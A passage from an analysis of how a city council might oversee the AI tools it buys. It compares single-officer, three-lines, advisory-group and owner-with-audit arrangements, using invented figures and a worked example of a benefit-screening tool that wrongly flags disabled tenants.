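| Two, independent, either can stop a tool | 4% | 19% |
| Two, half of misses with a shared cause, either can stop | 11% | 19% |
| Ten, half of misses with a shared cause, any can stop | 10% | 65% |
| Two, independent, each catching only 55%, either can stop | 20% | 19% |
| Two, each catching only 66%, half of misses shared, either can stop | 20% | 19% |
| Two, independent, both must agree to stop | 36% | 1% |

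All these percentages are invented. They are based on the assumptions that every reviewer examines every tool, that the reviewers' false alarms are unrelated, that each reviewer's false alarm rate stays at 10% when they are less careful, and that an objection stops the tool. An adviser who could not stop the tool would achieve less.

Whether a second reviewer is worth having depends on how much harm a delay does. If the city buys 120 tools over ten years and 12 are harmful, a second independent reviewer with the authority to stop a tool catches about two more harmful tools and stops about ten more sound ones. That is five needless delays for each harmful tool caught, or nine if half of the misses have a cause that both reviewers share. Nine delays are too many for software that transcribes meetings, but may be worthwhile for software that can hold back people's rent money, especially if the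 city can settle a false alarm in a week.

Departments can cancel the benefit by testing less in response. If two reviewers miss 11% of harmful tools instead of 20%, but departments bring in 1.8 times as many harmful tools as a result of testing less, about the same number reach the public as before.

Duplication also takes time. If the city hires a second officer, the two can split the 40 tools or both review all 40. Splitting relieves overload but gives each tool only one reviewer. Reviewing everything twice catches more faults only if both officers have time to do it properly. Two officers who each skim every tool and independently catch one fault in five would together catch 36%, while two who split the list would catch 80% if a thorough review catches four faults in five. An overloaded organisation should generally split the work first and reserve second reviews for the tools that can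 do the most harm.

### One faulty tool under four arrangements

Suppose that 10,000 households in the invented city claim housing benefit, and that 1,000 of them also get a disability payment every four weeks. They receive 13 payments a year, so one month each year has two. The vendor trained its screening tool on claims from a country that pays monthly, so the tool often mistakes the extra payment for undeclared income. In a year it wrongly flags 300 of these households (30%) and 180 of the other 9,000 (2%). The vendor's brochure gives the overall rate of 4.8%, which sounds acceptable.

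Suppose the data protection officer is the only person responsible for checking the tool, and she has two hours to do it. She sees the 4.8% and a completed form, which has no question about disability. Separate figures for disabled tenants would show her the fault at once, but she has 39 other tools and doesn't know how the city pays disabled people, so she doesn't think to ask for them and signs. Caseworkers soon notice that many of the flagged claims are from disabled tenants, but assume that she has looked into it. Even if she had found the fault, the head of benefits could still have gone ahead, and if she had resigned in the spring, the tool would have gone live without any review.

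In the three-lines arrangement, the benefits department tests the tool, the officer reviews the test, and a city auditor checks ten of the 40 tools each year. The department has the best chance of catching the fault because it knows about the four-weekly payments, but it may test only whether the tool saves money. The officer assumes the department has considered disabled tenants because it deals with them every day. Both rely on the vendor's 4.8% figure, so their misses have a shared cause.

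An auditor who picks tools at random has a 25% chance of checking the screener in the first year. One who starts with tools that can withhold money would certainly check it that year. How the auditor checks it matters just as much. A hurried auditor would accept a signature on the form, while one who asked to see the results for disabled claimants would find that nobody had produced any. The council would then learn of the fault, though perhaps after 300 households had been affected.

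The deputy chief executive sets up an advisory group of five people from law, IT, finance, social services and data protection, and makes the final decision personally. The member from social services knows about the four-weekly payments. If each member read the full papers and had an independent 30% chance of spotting the fault, the chance that at least one would spot it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But if the group only sees a 20-minute presentation by the vendor, all five get the same incomplete information, and the member from social services may never learn that the tool looks at payment dates.

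The group can keep meeting if the city loses any one member. But even when the group finds the fault, the deputy chief executive, who has promised the council savings by April, may overrule it. If families then complain, the deputy chief executive can say that experts considered the tool, and each expert can say that the decision was not theirs. The city can make it harder to avoid responsibility this way by recording who read what, what they advised and why the deputy chief executive disagreed.

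Under this arrangement, each department has an owner for its AI tools, with an outside audit. The head of benefits signs a statement, like a British senior manager's, accepting responsibility for the screener. The statement requires the head to take reasonable steps, including checking the screener's results for different groups of tenants. The data protection officer still advises. Caseworkers who see a pattern of faults report to the person who can switch the tool off that afternoon, which is the shortest route from noticing a fault to ending it.

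The head of benefits also chose the tool and has a savings target, so may be slow to look for problems. An auditor from another council therefore runs the previous year's claims through the tool and compares the two groups, which makes a gap between 30% and 2% easy to see. An audit before launch would catch the fault before any household loses money, but if the auditor only comes once a year, the fault could last almost a year. The arrangement also fails for any tool that nobody has put on the list, and for a tool that benefits and social services share if each department thinks the other owns it.

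In all four cases, the fault is the same and somebody in the city knows about the four-weekly payments. The arrangements differ in whether that knowledge reaches someone who will look at the right figures and can stop the tool.

### Comparing the arrangements

In the table, E marks points that a survey, audit, court case or inquiry has documented in at least one real organisation with a comparable arrangement, and R marks points that rest on reasoning alone. An E does not show how often something happens. Much of the evidence comes from banks, national agencies and AI companies, so it applies to a city council only by analogy.

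| | Sole officer | Three lines | Advisory group under an executive | Owners with outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overload** | High risk. Many data protection officers have little time for the role (E) | Lower if the city hires more specialists, unchanged if it only renames the existing ones (R) | High risk if members keep their full-time jobs (R) | Spread across departments, but owners fit it around other work (R) |
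| **Capture** | High risk. Organisations give these officers conflicting second jobs (E) | Possible. JPMorgan's reviewers approved a faulty formula, with signs of pressure from the traders (E) | High risk, as the executive chooses the members (R) | High for owners, who judge their own tools, and lower for the auditor (R) |
| **Sidelining** | High risk. The Dutch tax administration consulted its officer more than a year late (E) | Possible. JPMorgan's traders breached their limits more than 330 times (E) | Possible. Microsoft tested GPT-4 without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI (E) | Low for owners, who hold the authority. Agencies in New South Wales left many audit findings unfixed (E) |
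| **Loss of the officer** | High risk. Some organisations could not replace theirs (E) | Low, as auditors should notice an unfilled post (R) | Low, as the other members remain (R) | Low. British firms reported better handovers, though to their own regulator (E) |
| **Nobody responsible** | Hidden. Organisations assign the officer duties that the law gives to managers (E) | Possible. The parliamentary commission found that banks had blurred responsibilities (E) | Possible, as the executive relies on the group and the members on each other (R) | Low for listed tools. Most of the PRA's supervisors found that named duties helped (E). Unlisted tools have no owner (R) |
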